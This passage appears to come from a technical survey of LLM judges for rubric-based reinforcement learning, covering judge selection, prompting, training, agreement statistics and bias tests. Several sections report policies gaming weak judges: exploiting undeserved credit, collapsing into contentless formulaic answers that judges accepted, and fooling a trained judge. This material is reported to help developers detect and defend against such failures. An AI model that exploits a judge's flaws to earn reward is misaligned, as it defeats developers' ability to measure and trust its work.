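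This works well when a policy already determines which answer is better. For the fever question, a doctor would first have to rank some replies. Fan and colleagues adapted the idea by training a small network to choose the weights. In nine of ten settings, its weights ordered more groups correctly than equal weights did. The benchmark's own importance weights did worse than equal weights in four of the ten. But the right order in that test depends only on how many criteria an answer meets, so weights that reflect importance were unlikely to help.

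### Comparing answers within the group

Comparisons are most attractive for work like fiction, where it is hard to say what makes a story a 7. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Alibaba trained a judge model to read two pieces of writing, state principles for judging them, criticize both and score them against each other. To avoid comparing every pair of answers in a group, they picked one at random as the reference and compared the others with it, which takes 15 comparisons for 16 answers. An answer that beat the reference got an advantage of +1, and the rest got −1.

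If the reference were reply B, then A and D would get +1, and B and C would get −1. If it were A, only D would get +1, and A would get −1 despite being the second-best reply. If it were D, every reply would get −1, so the method discards groups with results this lopsided. Over many groups, the effects of choosing the reference at random should even out.

On the team's own writing test, a 32-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 3.84, compared with 2.83 for one trained with GRPO and an ordinary reward model. The reward model predicted human preferences better, with 64.7% accuracy against 57.5% on one test set. But the policy trained with it sometimes wrote gibberish, and its passages of self-praise were about seven times as long as the other policy's. It still scored higher on WritingBench, so public benchmarks can miss such failures. The experiment changed both the judge and the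 update rule, so it doesn't show how much the comparisons contributed.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, February 2026), from Alibaba, has a judge list the important differences between two answers and write weighted criteria for them. The judge then scores each criterion from −2 to +2, and a program takes the weighted average. If A and D both name warning signs but D describes them more clearly, D can gain a point where a met/not-met verdict would treat the two answers as equal. As in *Writing-Zero*, each answer is compared with one chosen at random from its group. Programs check strict requirements separately, and the results raise or lower the reward.

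In one experiment, the same policy was trained on the same data with three different rewards. The policy averaged 68.4 over five benchmarks with an ordinary reward model, 69.4 when the new system scored answers one at a time, and 71.3 when it compared them. About half of the gain from comparing came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges creative writing. Although the average favors comparisons, the comparison version scored lowest of the three on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding.

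Comparisons also took a lot of computing power. The judge ran on 128 graphics processors, and scoring took 45% of the time in each training step, more than writing the answers did. The rewards also don't measure progress, because the policy's answers are compared with its own other answers. As the policy improves, so do those references, and it still wins about half the time.

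## Choosing, instructing and training the judge

Training requires an enormous number of judgments. In a medical experiment for *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a policy on 12,519 prompts. The policy went through the prompts five times and wrote 16 answers to each prompt every time, or about a million answers in total. The rubrics averaged 26 criteria in a sample of 500 prompts, so the judge made roughly 26 million judgments. At that scale, developers want the cheapest judge that is accurate enough. They can make a cheap judge more accurate by giving it more information, wording the request better or training it.

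### Price and accuracy

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues tested several possible judges on a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They compared each judge's verdicts with the majority vote of a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). In the table, undeserved credit means the judge marked a criterion as met but the panel did not, and missed credit means the reverse.

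| Judge | Agreement, medical | Undeserved credit, medical | Missed credit, medical | Agreement, science | Undeserved credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 90.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 2.9% | 84.8% | 13.0% |
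| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

Mahmoud and colleagues call the two kinds of error false-positive and false-negative rates, but each judge's agreement and errors add up to about 100%, so the errors seem to be shares of all verdicts. The share of unmet criteria that a judge accepts must therefore be higher. For example, if the panel rejected 70% of the medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini accepted about 15% of the rejected criteria and Qwen3-30B-A3B 53%. A judge that rejected everything would then agree with the panel 70% of the time, which is more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B did.

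Every judge gave undeserved credit more often than it withheld deserved credit. Undeserved credit is the more dangerous error in training because the policy can learn to write whatever earns it.

Mahmoud and colleagues say, without giving prices, that GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which is partly why weak judges remain common. Size alone is a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B did almost as well as GPT-OSS-120B with about a sixth of the parameters, and much better than the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. Accuracy can also depend on the subject. GPT-4o-mini's agreement was 7 points lower on science than on medicine, while GPT-5's hardly changed, which is a reason to test a judge on the kind of answers it will score.

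A mid-priced model may be good enough to serve as the judge. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes training on about 900 tasks, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria, using GPT-5-mini as the judge. Because the judge was a different model from the policy, the two were also less likely to share weaknesses.

Among recent models, a more expensive judge may be no better than a cheaper one. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 graded answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams no better than the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Using more judges hardly helped either. Average reliability was 0.923 with two judges and 0.922 with six, where 1 is perfect. But what counts as a good answer to an exam question is usually fairly settled, so these results may not carry over to a short story or a research plan.

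A good rubric can partly make up for a weak judge. Gunjal and colleagues took practitioner-approved answers to HealthBench prompts and edited each one to make a worse version. Judges of different sizes then rated both versions from 1 to 10. With a rubric, every judge picked out the approved answer more often, and the smallest judges improved the most. This makes sense, because a judge doesn't need to know that aspirin is dangerous for a feverish child if checking for aspirin is one of the criteria. Still, some judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' table were poor even though all of them had rubrics.

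### What the judge sees

A judge can work with very little information. The judge in *V-Rubrics* checks descriptions of images without seeing the images. It receives only the description and one criterion, so the criterion has to state whatever the judge needs to know about the image. This takes little compute, but the judge can't detect an invented detail that no criterion covers.

Developers can also give the judge privileged information, which is information that the policy doesn't have. The simplest kind is a reference answer. In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench comparison, ratings from 1 to 10 were a much better reward when the judge had one. Comparing an answer with a reference takes less medical knowledge than assessing it from scratch. But the judge may mark down a good answer for differing from the reference, which is also a risk with criteria drawn from an expert's answer.

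Source documents help a judge check claims that it can't verify from memory. A judge that reads only the bank's memo can assess whether an interest figure is plausible, but it needs the company's accounts to check whether the figure is right. The survey by Chen, Han and colleagues describes rubrics that check answers against outside knowledge bases. A judge with a search tool could look up the facts, but it might have to repeat the search for each of the 16 answers in a group. DR Tulu's developers avoided this by searching the web before writing the criteria, so one search served every answer to the prompt.

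The extra information can also be a set of rules. In 2024 OpenAI used deliberative alignment, a method in which a judge scored answers using the company's written safety specifications. The policy didn't have the specifications in its prompt, so it had to learn the rules well enough to apply them from memory. The method also suits a company whose rules are too long to include in every conversation.

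### How to ask for a verdict

Mahmoud and colleagues gave every judge the same instructions. The judge receives the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric, and for each criterion it writes a short explanation followed by "true" or "false". The instructions also settle three points that judges could easily read differently:

- If a criterion has several parts, the answer must meet all of them.
- If a criterion gives examples after "such as" or "including", one example is enough. A reply to the parent that mentions only trouble breathing would therefore meet the criterion for naming a warning sign.
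- If a criterion describes a fault, the judge marks whether the fault is present, not whether the answer is good. For "Recommends aspirin", a safe reply gets "false".

Without the last rule, a judge could mark the safe reply "true" and trigger the penalty for recommending aspirin. Even with these instructions, the judges often accepted a criterion during training when the answer met only part of it.

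The judge writes its explanation before its verdict because a language model generates text in order, so an explanation written after the verdict could only justify it. *RubricEval* (2026), a test of judges on instruction following, found that reasoning first made verdicts more reliable. However, the judge has to write much more text this way.

*RubricEval* also found that judges were more reliable when they checked each criterion in a separate request, probably because they can miss items when checking a long list at once. Other results suggest that using separate requests matters less. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the two methods on medical answers, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) made 27 such comparisons and found a significant difference in only two, each of about 6 points.

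Separate requests cost more, but not in proportion to their number. In the same study, judging with Luna cost $1.84 with one request per criterion, which was 1.82 times the $1.01 it cost with one request per rubric. With a DeepSeek model, the ratio was 1.56. Providers charge less for text that they have recently processed, and separate requests repeat most of their text. Without this discount, the ratios would have been 2.36 and 1.83. A single request per rubric is the obvious choice if the judge does equally well either way, but developers have to check whether it does for their own judge and rubrics.

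### Teaching a judge to reason

A developer can also train the judge. If one of two answers is known to be better, the judge's choice is either right or wrong, so a program can compute the judge's reward even when the answers are open-ended. In 2025 several groups used this kind of reward to teach judges to reason before deciding.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge that writes principles for each question, uses them to criticize each answer, and then scores each answer from 1 to 10. An early experiment had shown that the quality of the principles matters. On difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without principles, 75.9% with principles it had written itself, and 77.8% when the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct scores.

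Training had two stages. The judge first learned to imitate judgments that had ranked the answers correctly. The researchers left out questions on which every sampled judgment was right, because they were too easy to learn from. The judge was then trained with GRPO, receiving a reward of +1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 if it didn't. This second stage raised the average benchmark score from 68.8 to 69.9. A version that didn't write principles reached 67.5.

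DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same answers several times and add up the scores. The average was 67.9 with one randomly sampled judgment, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. When a second model discarded the less reliable half of the 32 judgments, the average rose to 72.8. Adding up scores also makes ties less likely, because 32 scores from 1 to 10 can give 289 different totals. But most of the gain from repeated judging came from the first eight judgments, and even eight would multiply the computation needed to judge a million answers.

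*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to first classify each question as chat or reasoning. For a chat question, the judge writes a weighted rubric, explains why it chose those criteria and compares the two answers. For a reasoning question, such as maths or code, it solves the problem itself before choosing the better answer. It learned to do this from about 8,700 examples of stronger models' reasoning, and then from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices.

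A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 81.2 on three benchmarks, compared with 77.7 for GPT-4o and 78.8 for the best conventional reward model in the comparison. Most of its lead over that reward model came from RM-Bench, where two of the four categories are maths and code. On RewardBench it scored lower than the reward model, at 91.4 against 95.1. The average is therefore weaker evidence about performance on open-ended tasks than it seems.

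Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, give a clearer view of this because they report open-ended and checkable tasks separately. Their training used no human preferences. For 17,000 chat prompts, a model altered the user's request and answered the altered version, which gave a plausible but worse answer to the original. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer was simply wrong. To stop the judge from favoring whichever answer came first, one of the rewards required it to choose correctly in both orders. The table shows how often the judges picked the right answer, where guessing would score about 50%:

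| Judge | Human preferences in chat | Answers that a rule can check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 56.4% | 54.7% |
| J1 8B | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before training | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| J1 70B | 66.3% | 72.9% |

Training improved the larger judge by 7.2 points on checkable answers but only 0.4 on human preferences. Human preferences are noisy, which may limit how well any judge can predict them. Even DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, scored only 68.0% on them. But developers most need judges for tasks without checkable answers, where the larger judge barely improved. J1's training pairs may also be too easy, since an answer to the wrong question is easier to spot than the small differences a judge has to notice among 16 answers from the same policy.

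### Getting each criterion right

These judges learn to pick the better answer, but a reward that adds up rubric criteria depends on a correct verdict for each one. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that Meta trained to give these verdicts. Annotators marked whether answers met each rubric criterion and explained why. Meta first trained a Llama 4 Maverick model to imitate these evaluations on about 5,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000, with a reward equal to the share of the model's verdicts that matched the annotators'.

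The judge's agreement with new human labels, measured by F1 score, rose from 0.515 before training to 0.656 after imitation and 0.728 after reinforcement learning. The F1 score accounts for both undeserved and missed credit, and a perfect judge scores 1. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 without any special training, so Meta's trained model was about level with a judge Meta could already have paid to use. Owning the judge still has advantages, because no outside provider can change or withdraw it halfway through a project.

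He and colleagues used the judge to train another copy of Llama 4 Maverick, and the share of AdvancedIF prompts on which it met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. A different judge, o3-mini, did the scoring, which makes the gain more convincing. However, they don't give a score for a policy trained with the original judge, saying only that policies fooled it more easily, so it isn't clear how much of the 6.7-point gain came from training the judge.

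A November 2026 experiment found that rewarding only the final choice can make individual verdicts worse. Suppose a judge correctly prefers reply D to reply B for the parent with the feverish child. It might then mark D as better on every criterion, including one that both replies meet equally well. It would still get its full reward, because the final choice was right. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, measured this by comparing a judge's verdicts with evaluations based on detailed human feedback:

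| How the judge learned | Picks the preferred answer | Right on individual criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning on the final choice | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning with STEP-GRM | 76.7% | 65.8% |

The STEP-GRM method uses a second model to check the judge's verdicts during training. This model takes the two answers and a single criterion as input and outputs which answer is better on that criterion, or that they tie. It isn't given the judge's final choice, so the judge can't get this part of the reward just by marking the answer it chose as better on every criterion. During training, the method also uses a good reference rubric as privileged information, emphasizing the parts of the judge's text that would be more likely if the judge were given that rubric.

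Checking the verdicts mattered most. Accuracy on individual criteria fell to 56.5% without this check, compared with 63.4% without the reference rubric. The method is an advance over judges such as DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1, whose rewards depended only on their final scores or choices. But even the full method got about a third of the individual verdicts wrong.

### Judging without writing

Judges became slower as they learned to reason. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) describes a trend toward longer explanations and argues that the best form of reasoning depends on the task. Several projects from 2026 try to keep the benefit of reasoning while using less computation. The judge in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) can switch between quick scores and slow reasoning, and the one in *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) replaces its written evaluation with a compressed numerical form. *RubriX* (2026)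 aims to reduce the computation a judge spends rereading every description in the rubric for each judgment. Yazdani and colleagues reduce the number of requests by using their statistical model of the criteria to choose which criteria to check.

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie and colleagues went further and used a judge that writes nothing at all. When a language model reads an answer and a criterion, it represents them internally as long lists of numbers. A simple classifier, called a probe, can learn to predict from these numbers whether the answer meets the criterion. The language model itself doesn't change. Xie and colleagues compared three ways of getting a verdict from the same models on science questions, using an F1 score averaged over met and unmet criteria, with GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard:

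| How the judge gives its verdict | 1.7 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Writes its verdict | 0.443 | 0.609 |
| Compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 0.449 | 0.756 |
| Probe | 0.835 | 0.864 |

So the small model had much of the information it needed but couldn't reliably express it in words. The probe used as a reward was trained on 3,766 GPT-4o verdicts, which cost about $2.43 in total. But a probe needs training examples from the subject it will judge. One trained on science scored 0.718 on medical criteria, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medicine.

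They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each judge. Training with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, and judging took 2.3 hours of computing time. Training with the 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts raised the score to 0.594, and judging took 25 hours. The whole run was only about a fifth shorter with the probe, because many judgments can run at once and the policy still has to write its answers. GPT-4o also gave the final scores, which may favor the probe because it learned from GPT-4o. But the policy trained with the probe also improved on a multiple-choice science exam, from 33.5% to 38.8%.

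The larger probes were slightly more accurate on the fixed set of answers but trained worse policies. The policy scored 0.588 when trained with the 4-billion-parameter probe and 0.506 with the 8-billion-parameter one, so the most accurate judge in a test isn't necessarily the best one to train with. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave extreme rewards more often, which left GRPO with smaller differences between the answers in a group. They trained only one kind of policy, and the best probe size may differ for other policies.

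## Testing the judge for error and bias

A developer can test a judge before training by having experts and the judge mark the same few hundred criteria on real answers, then comparing their verdicts. The results are easy to misread because even a useless judge can agree with experts most of the time.

### Agreement and chance

Suppose experts mark 80 of 100 criteria as met, and a judge marks all 100 as met. Percent agreement, the share of verdicts that match, is 80%, even though the judge could have given the same verdicts without reading the answers.

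Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*_o, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*_e, given how often each rater uses each verdict:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here the experts say "met" 80% of the time and the judge always does, so the two would agree by chance 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 80% of the time. The observed agreement is also 80%, so kappa is zero.

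Macro-F1 also exposes such a judge. It starts with a separate score for each verdict:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{times both gave the verdict}}{\text{times the judge gave it} + \text{times the experts gave it}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. The table compares the first judge with one that wrongly accepts ten criteria and wrongly rejects ten others:

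| | Marks everything as met | Makes ten errors each way |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.38 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| False-positive rate | 100% | 50% |

Even the second judge accepts half of the unmet criteria, which is a serious flaw in a source of reward.

Real verdicts can be just as lopsided. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time in HealthBench's physician check. A judge that accepted everything would therefore agree with the physicians about 77% of the time. At that rate, a developer needs about 435 expert verdicts to get 100 unmet criteria. If the judge accepted 10 of those 100, its actual false-positive rate could plausibly be up to 6 points above or below 10%.

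Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had compared in pairs. The judges' agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51. This correction explains only part of the gap, because the percentages leave out pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them.

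An average can also hide a criterion that the judge applies badly. In a test of answers to users showing signs of psychosis, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found that three judges' average kappa with the human consensus was 0.66. On individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 for one judge to 1.00 for another.

Test–retest consistency measures how often a judge repeats its verdict on the same answer. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five recent models score some items three times. Between two runs, GPT-6 Luna's verdicts on HealthBench criteria differed 8.6% of the time, and its 1-to-5 ratings of news summaries differed 24.6% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 never changed a HealthBench verdict. Consistency doesn't show that a judge is accurate, however, because a judge that marks every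 criterion as met is also perfectly consistent.

### When experts disagree

On a yes-or-no criterion where two experts disagree, a judge can match only one of them. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench cases, so a judge can agree with individual physicians at most about 89% of the time, even if it matches both physicians whenever they agree.

That is still higher than the physicians' 77.5% agreement with each other, so a judge can agree with experts more than they agree among themselves without knowing more than they do. It only has to give the verdict that most experts would give. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) found this pattern when three financial analysts and three models checked 4,052 criteria on research reports. The table compares its results with those from other tests:

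| Test | Measure | Judge and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench's physician check, reported by Borgohain and Mariathas | Agreement | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| GDPval's automated grader, reported by Patwardhan and colleagues | Agreement, with half credit | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Finance and law criteria, reported by Akyürek and colleagues | Kappa | 0.605 (GPT-4.1) | 0.589 |
| Financial reports, in *FinResearchBench II* | Kappa | 0.694 | 0.622 |

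The percentages aren't comparable across rows. HealthBench's figures can't be simple shares of matching verdicts, since physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases. For GDPval, a preference for one answer counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the other as 0, and agreement is 1 minus the gap between two ratings. A grader that rated every pair a tie would score at least 50%, so 65.7% is less impressive than it sounds. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably. The grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because it is an OpenAI model too.

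GPT-4.1, which OpenAI used as HealthBench's judge in 2025, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Han and Kim's panel of five models, including Claude Opus 5.5, reached 0.681 against the physicians' majority verdict on a sample of the same data. These figures suggest that newer models alone won't remove much of the disagreement with physicians, although the samples differed and the panel used low reasoning settings.

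How accurate a judge appears also depends on which human verdicts it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. If people hardly agree with each other, their ratings can't be used to test a judge. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), pairs of annotators rated 12 practice consultations for naturalness, fluency and coherence, and their agreement was close to zero on all three.

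Model judges can also agree with each other where experts don't. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models and three human examiners graded 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Average kappa was 0.71 among the models and 0.47 among the examiners. Most of the gap came from three answers on a point the regulations didn't cover, so the models' agreement on those answers shows only that they read the question the same way.

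Disagreement among model judges can still help identify ambiguous criteria. When the three models in *FinResearchBench II* split on a criterion, the analysts split on it 60% of the time. When both groups were unanimous, they gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time. Han and Kim tried to repair rubrics without human labels by having a model rewrite the criteria on which judges disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on a chance-corrected scale, but correlation with expert ratings barely changed, going from 0.501 to 0.494. The disagreements did not show how the experts interpreted the ambiguous criteria.

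The test should use the same instructions as training. With HealthBench's official prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, the macro-F1 of Han and Kim's panel fell from 0.681 to 0.619. The drop is surprising because other research has found that explaining first makes judges more reliable. In a preliminary check, two judges also passed a reply that consisted entirely of follow-up questions, on a criterion that required the reply to ask none. One of them correctly explained that the reply should fail, but still gave the verdict "true".

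### Random error and bias

A judge that rates the same reply 0.6 and then 0.7 is making random errors. A judge that gives bulleted replies 0.03 too much on average has a bias. If the bias is *b* and the random error has a standard deviation of *σ*, the expected squared error of an average of *n* independent ratings is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose the random error in a judge's ratings has a standard deviation *σ* of 0.10, and the judge rates replies with bullet points 0.03 too high. Averaging 16 ratings of each reply cuts the random error to 0.025 but leaves the bias at 0.03. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the spread of the group's rewards, so if the replies are otherwise equally good, removing the noise increases the advantage of those with bullet points.

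Training also averages out some of the judge's random errors, since each update draws on many answers. These errors push the policy in different directions and mostly slow training, while a bias pushes the policy the same way every time. However, a bias that shifts every score in a group by the same amount has no effect in GRPO.

Voting can make a bias worse. If a judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer 60% of the time, a majority of five independent votes will accept it 68% of the time. Using different models helps only if their biases differ, and *CARE* (2026) warns that biases can compound when developers combine several judges.

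A developer can measure random error by repeating judgments, but this won't reveal bias. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B had both the highest test–retest reliability, 0.992, and the strongest bias toward answers in one position. Setting a judge's temperature to zero, so that it nearly always picks the most probable next token, makes its verdicts more repeatable but no more accurate.

### Changing one thing at a time

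To find a bias, a developer can change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and see whether the verdict changes.

| Possible bias | Test | Correction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Show the same two answers in both orders | Judge both orders and treat a contradiction as a tie | Twice as many judgments, and more ties |
| Length | Pad an answer with sentences that add nothing | Tell the judge to ignore padding, or add a criterion against it | The judge may penalize useful detail |
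| Formatting | Remove headings, bullet points and bold type but keep the words | Remove them from every answer before judging | The judge can't reward formatting that helps the reader |
| Confident tone | Make the same claims with more or less certainty | Say in the criterion how certain the answer should be | More of the experts' time |
| Flattery | Add praise for the user, or reverse the opinion in the user's message | Add a criterion for correcting the user's mistakes | Someone has to foresee the mistakes |

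Order bias is the easiest to measure because swapping two answers leaves every word the same. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far each judge's share of first-position choices was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. They had turned off extended reasoning in several of the models, including GPT-5.4, so the results might differ with it on. They suggest checking that the gap is below 10 points before calling a highly consistent judge reliable, but a judge could pass that check and still choose one position nearly 60% of the time.

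A judge with a small gap may still be influenced by order, favoring the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. The share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped is a better measure. Among 16 judges, the median share was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Judges can be even less consistent on long answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

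*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts contradict each other. At GPT-5.2's rate, more than half the pairs in that dataset would become ties. Judging each pair once, in a random order, takes half as many judgments and turns the bias into random error, which training can average out over many groups.

Scoring one answer at a time avoids this problem, but the order of the criteria can still matter. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared checking each criterion in its own request with checking the whole rubric at once. With the whole rubric, a 3-billion-parameter judge marked more criteria as met, especially those early or in the middle of the list. GPT-OSS-20B's judgments changed much less. A developer can test for an order effect by shuffling the criteria.

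The evidence conflicts on whether answer length sways judges. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict, at most 0.010 for any of the 21 judges. That would be a large improvement on 2023, when padding often fooled judges. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, also notes that some newer models penalize filler.

However, *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did. Its correlation in the other study was only 0.010. Two small models favored longer answers slightly less than people did. When people called a pair a tie but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

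The two studies used different answers and measures, and neither padded an answer while keeping its content the same. A near-zero correlation therefore isn't enough to show that a judge is unaffected by length. The risk is also greater in training, where answers can grow far longer than those in a test set. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers as correct.

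Recent measurements of the other three biases are scarce. *EvalSafetyGap* says that Markdown formatting and bulleted lists can dominate a judgment even when the content is the same. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) says judges often prefer answers that confirm existing beliefs. These are summaries of earlier work, so they don't show how strong the biases are in a particular judge today.

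Tone is hard to test because certainty is often part of the content, as in the difference between "this is meningitis" and "this could be meningitis". A fairer test would state a fact that isn't in doubt, such as the danger of giving aspirin to a feverish child, once plainly and once with unnecessary hedging. To test for flattery, the parent could write in one version of the message that the fever is surely just teething, and in the other that it surely isn't. The judge should give the same verdicts in both cases to a reply that lists the warning signs and takes no position on teething.

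Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested how judges' ratings change when the same content is labeled as their own or another model's. Ten models rated sets of ready-made story ingredients, so writing style played no part. The average rating was about 4.9 out of 7 when the prompt labeled a set as the judge's own selection, and about 4.5 when it labeled the same sets as another model's. All ten judges gave higher ratings to sets labeled as their own, whether or not the label was true. A developer can avoid this bias simply by removing any sign of who wrote an answer.

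### Answers with nothing in them

Ordinary test sets contain real attempts to answer the question, so they can miss a judge's worst errors. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found such an error when a training run collapsed. The policy had begun to write very short, formulaic answers with no reasoning, and the judge was marking them correct.

They then gave a range of judges answers with no content, along with the questions and the correct reference answers. The judges accepted anywhere from almost none to over 80% of these answers, depending on the judge and the test. On one set of questions from many subjects, GPT-4o accepted about 10% on average and Claude 4 less than 1%. Larger judges weren't consistently better at rejecting them, and neither reasoning first nor taking a majority vote reliably solved the problem.

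Agreement statistics aren't enough to test a judge. Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to compare answers with references. Its kappa with GPT-4o's verdicts was 0.91, the joint highest in the comparison, but on one benchmark it accepted more than 10% of some kinds of answers with no content.

Zhao and colleagues fixed this by retraining the judge on its original 160,000 examples plus 20,000 contentless answers labeled as wrong. The retrained judge accepted almost none of the contentless answers in the tests, including kinds it hadn't seen in training. Its kappa with human verdicts was 0.90, so the retraining didn't make it too strict with ordinary answers. Removing the question from the judge's prompt also helped, but a judge that applies a rubric often needs the question to understand the answer.

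These tests compared answers with a reference, so the rates may differ for rubrics. A developer can check by submitting a blank reply, a generic opening and a good answer to a different question to the judge. None should earn credit for required content, though some rubrics give a blank reply points for avoiding errors.

### Do judge benchmarks predict results in training?

Public benchmarks rank judges by how often they pick the better of two answers. Developers can't use these rankings to skip most of this testing, because a judge's rank on one benchmark doesn't predict its rank on another, let alone how well it would work in training. Among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B was 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 was 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench. The rankings differ partly because MT-Bench reflects people's preferences while JudgeBench reflects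 objective correctness, and partly because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench are so close together that tiny differences change the order.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives evidence in favor of benchmarks. It tested 30 judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a phone. The judges with higher F1 scores also ranked the agents more accurately, with a correlation of 0.90. This may not hold for training on open-ended tasks, because the study used judges to rank finished agents, and whether an agent completed a phone task is a more factual question than whether a story is good. Precision, the share of the completions a judge accepted that were correct, didn't predict how well the judge ranked agents. It may matter much more in training, where undeserved credit is the more dangerous error.

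Zhang and colleagues tested the link between accuracy and training more directly, though they varied the verdict format and didn't compare judges by benchmark rank. They trained two small policies on medical and science prompts. In some runs the judge marked each criterion true or false, and in others it rated from 0 to 10 how well the answer met it. A stronger model scored the results.

The ratings gave better policies than the true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, they did so in seven of eight, even though they were less accurate than the verdicts in all four accuracy tests. One policy's score on ResearchQA, a science benchmark, rose from 0.557 to 0.589, but most gains were much smaller. Ratings probably did better because they produce fewer ties, so GRPO has more differences to learn from. The result fits the earlier experiment with probes, in which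 the most accurate judge didn't train the best policy.

A more accurate judge helped somewhat. With true-or-false verdicts, GPT-OSS-20B gave better results than the 3-billion-parameter judge in seven of eight comparisons, but for the stronger of the two policies the difference was always less than 0.01. So a large difference in accuracy between judges can have little effect on the policy.

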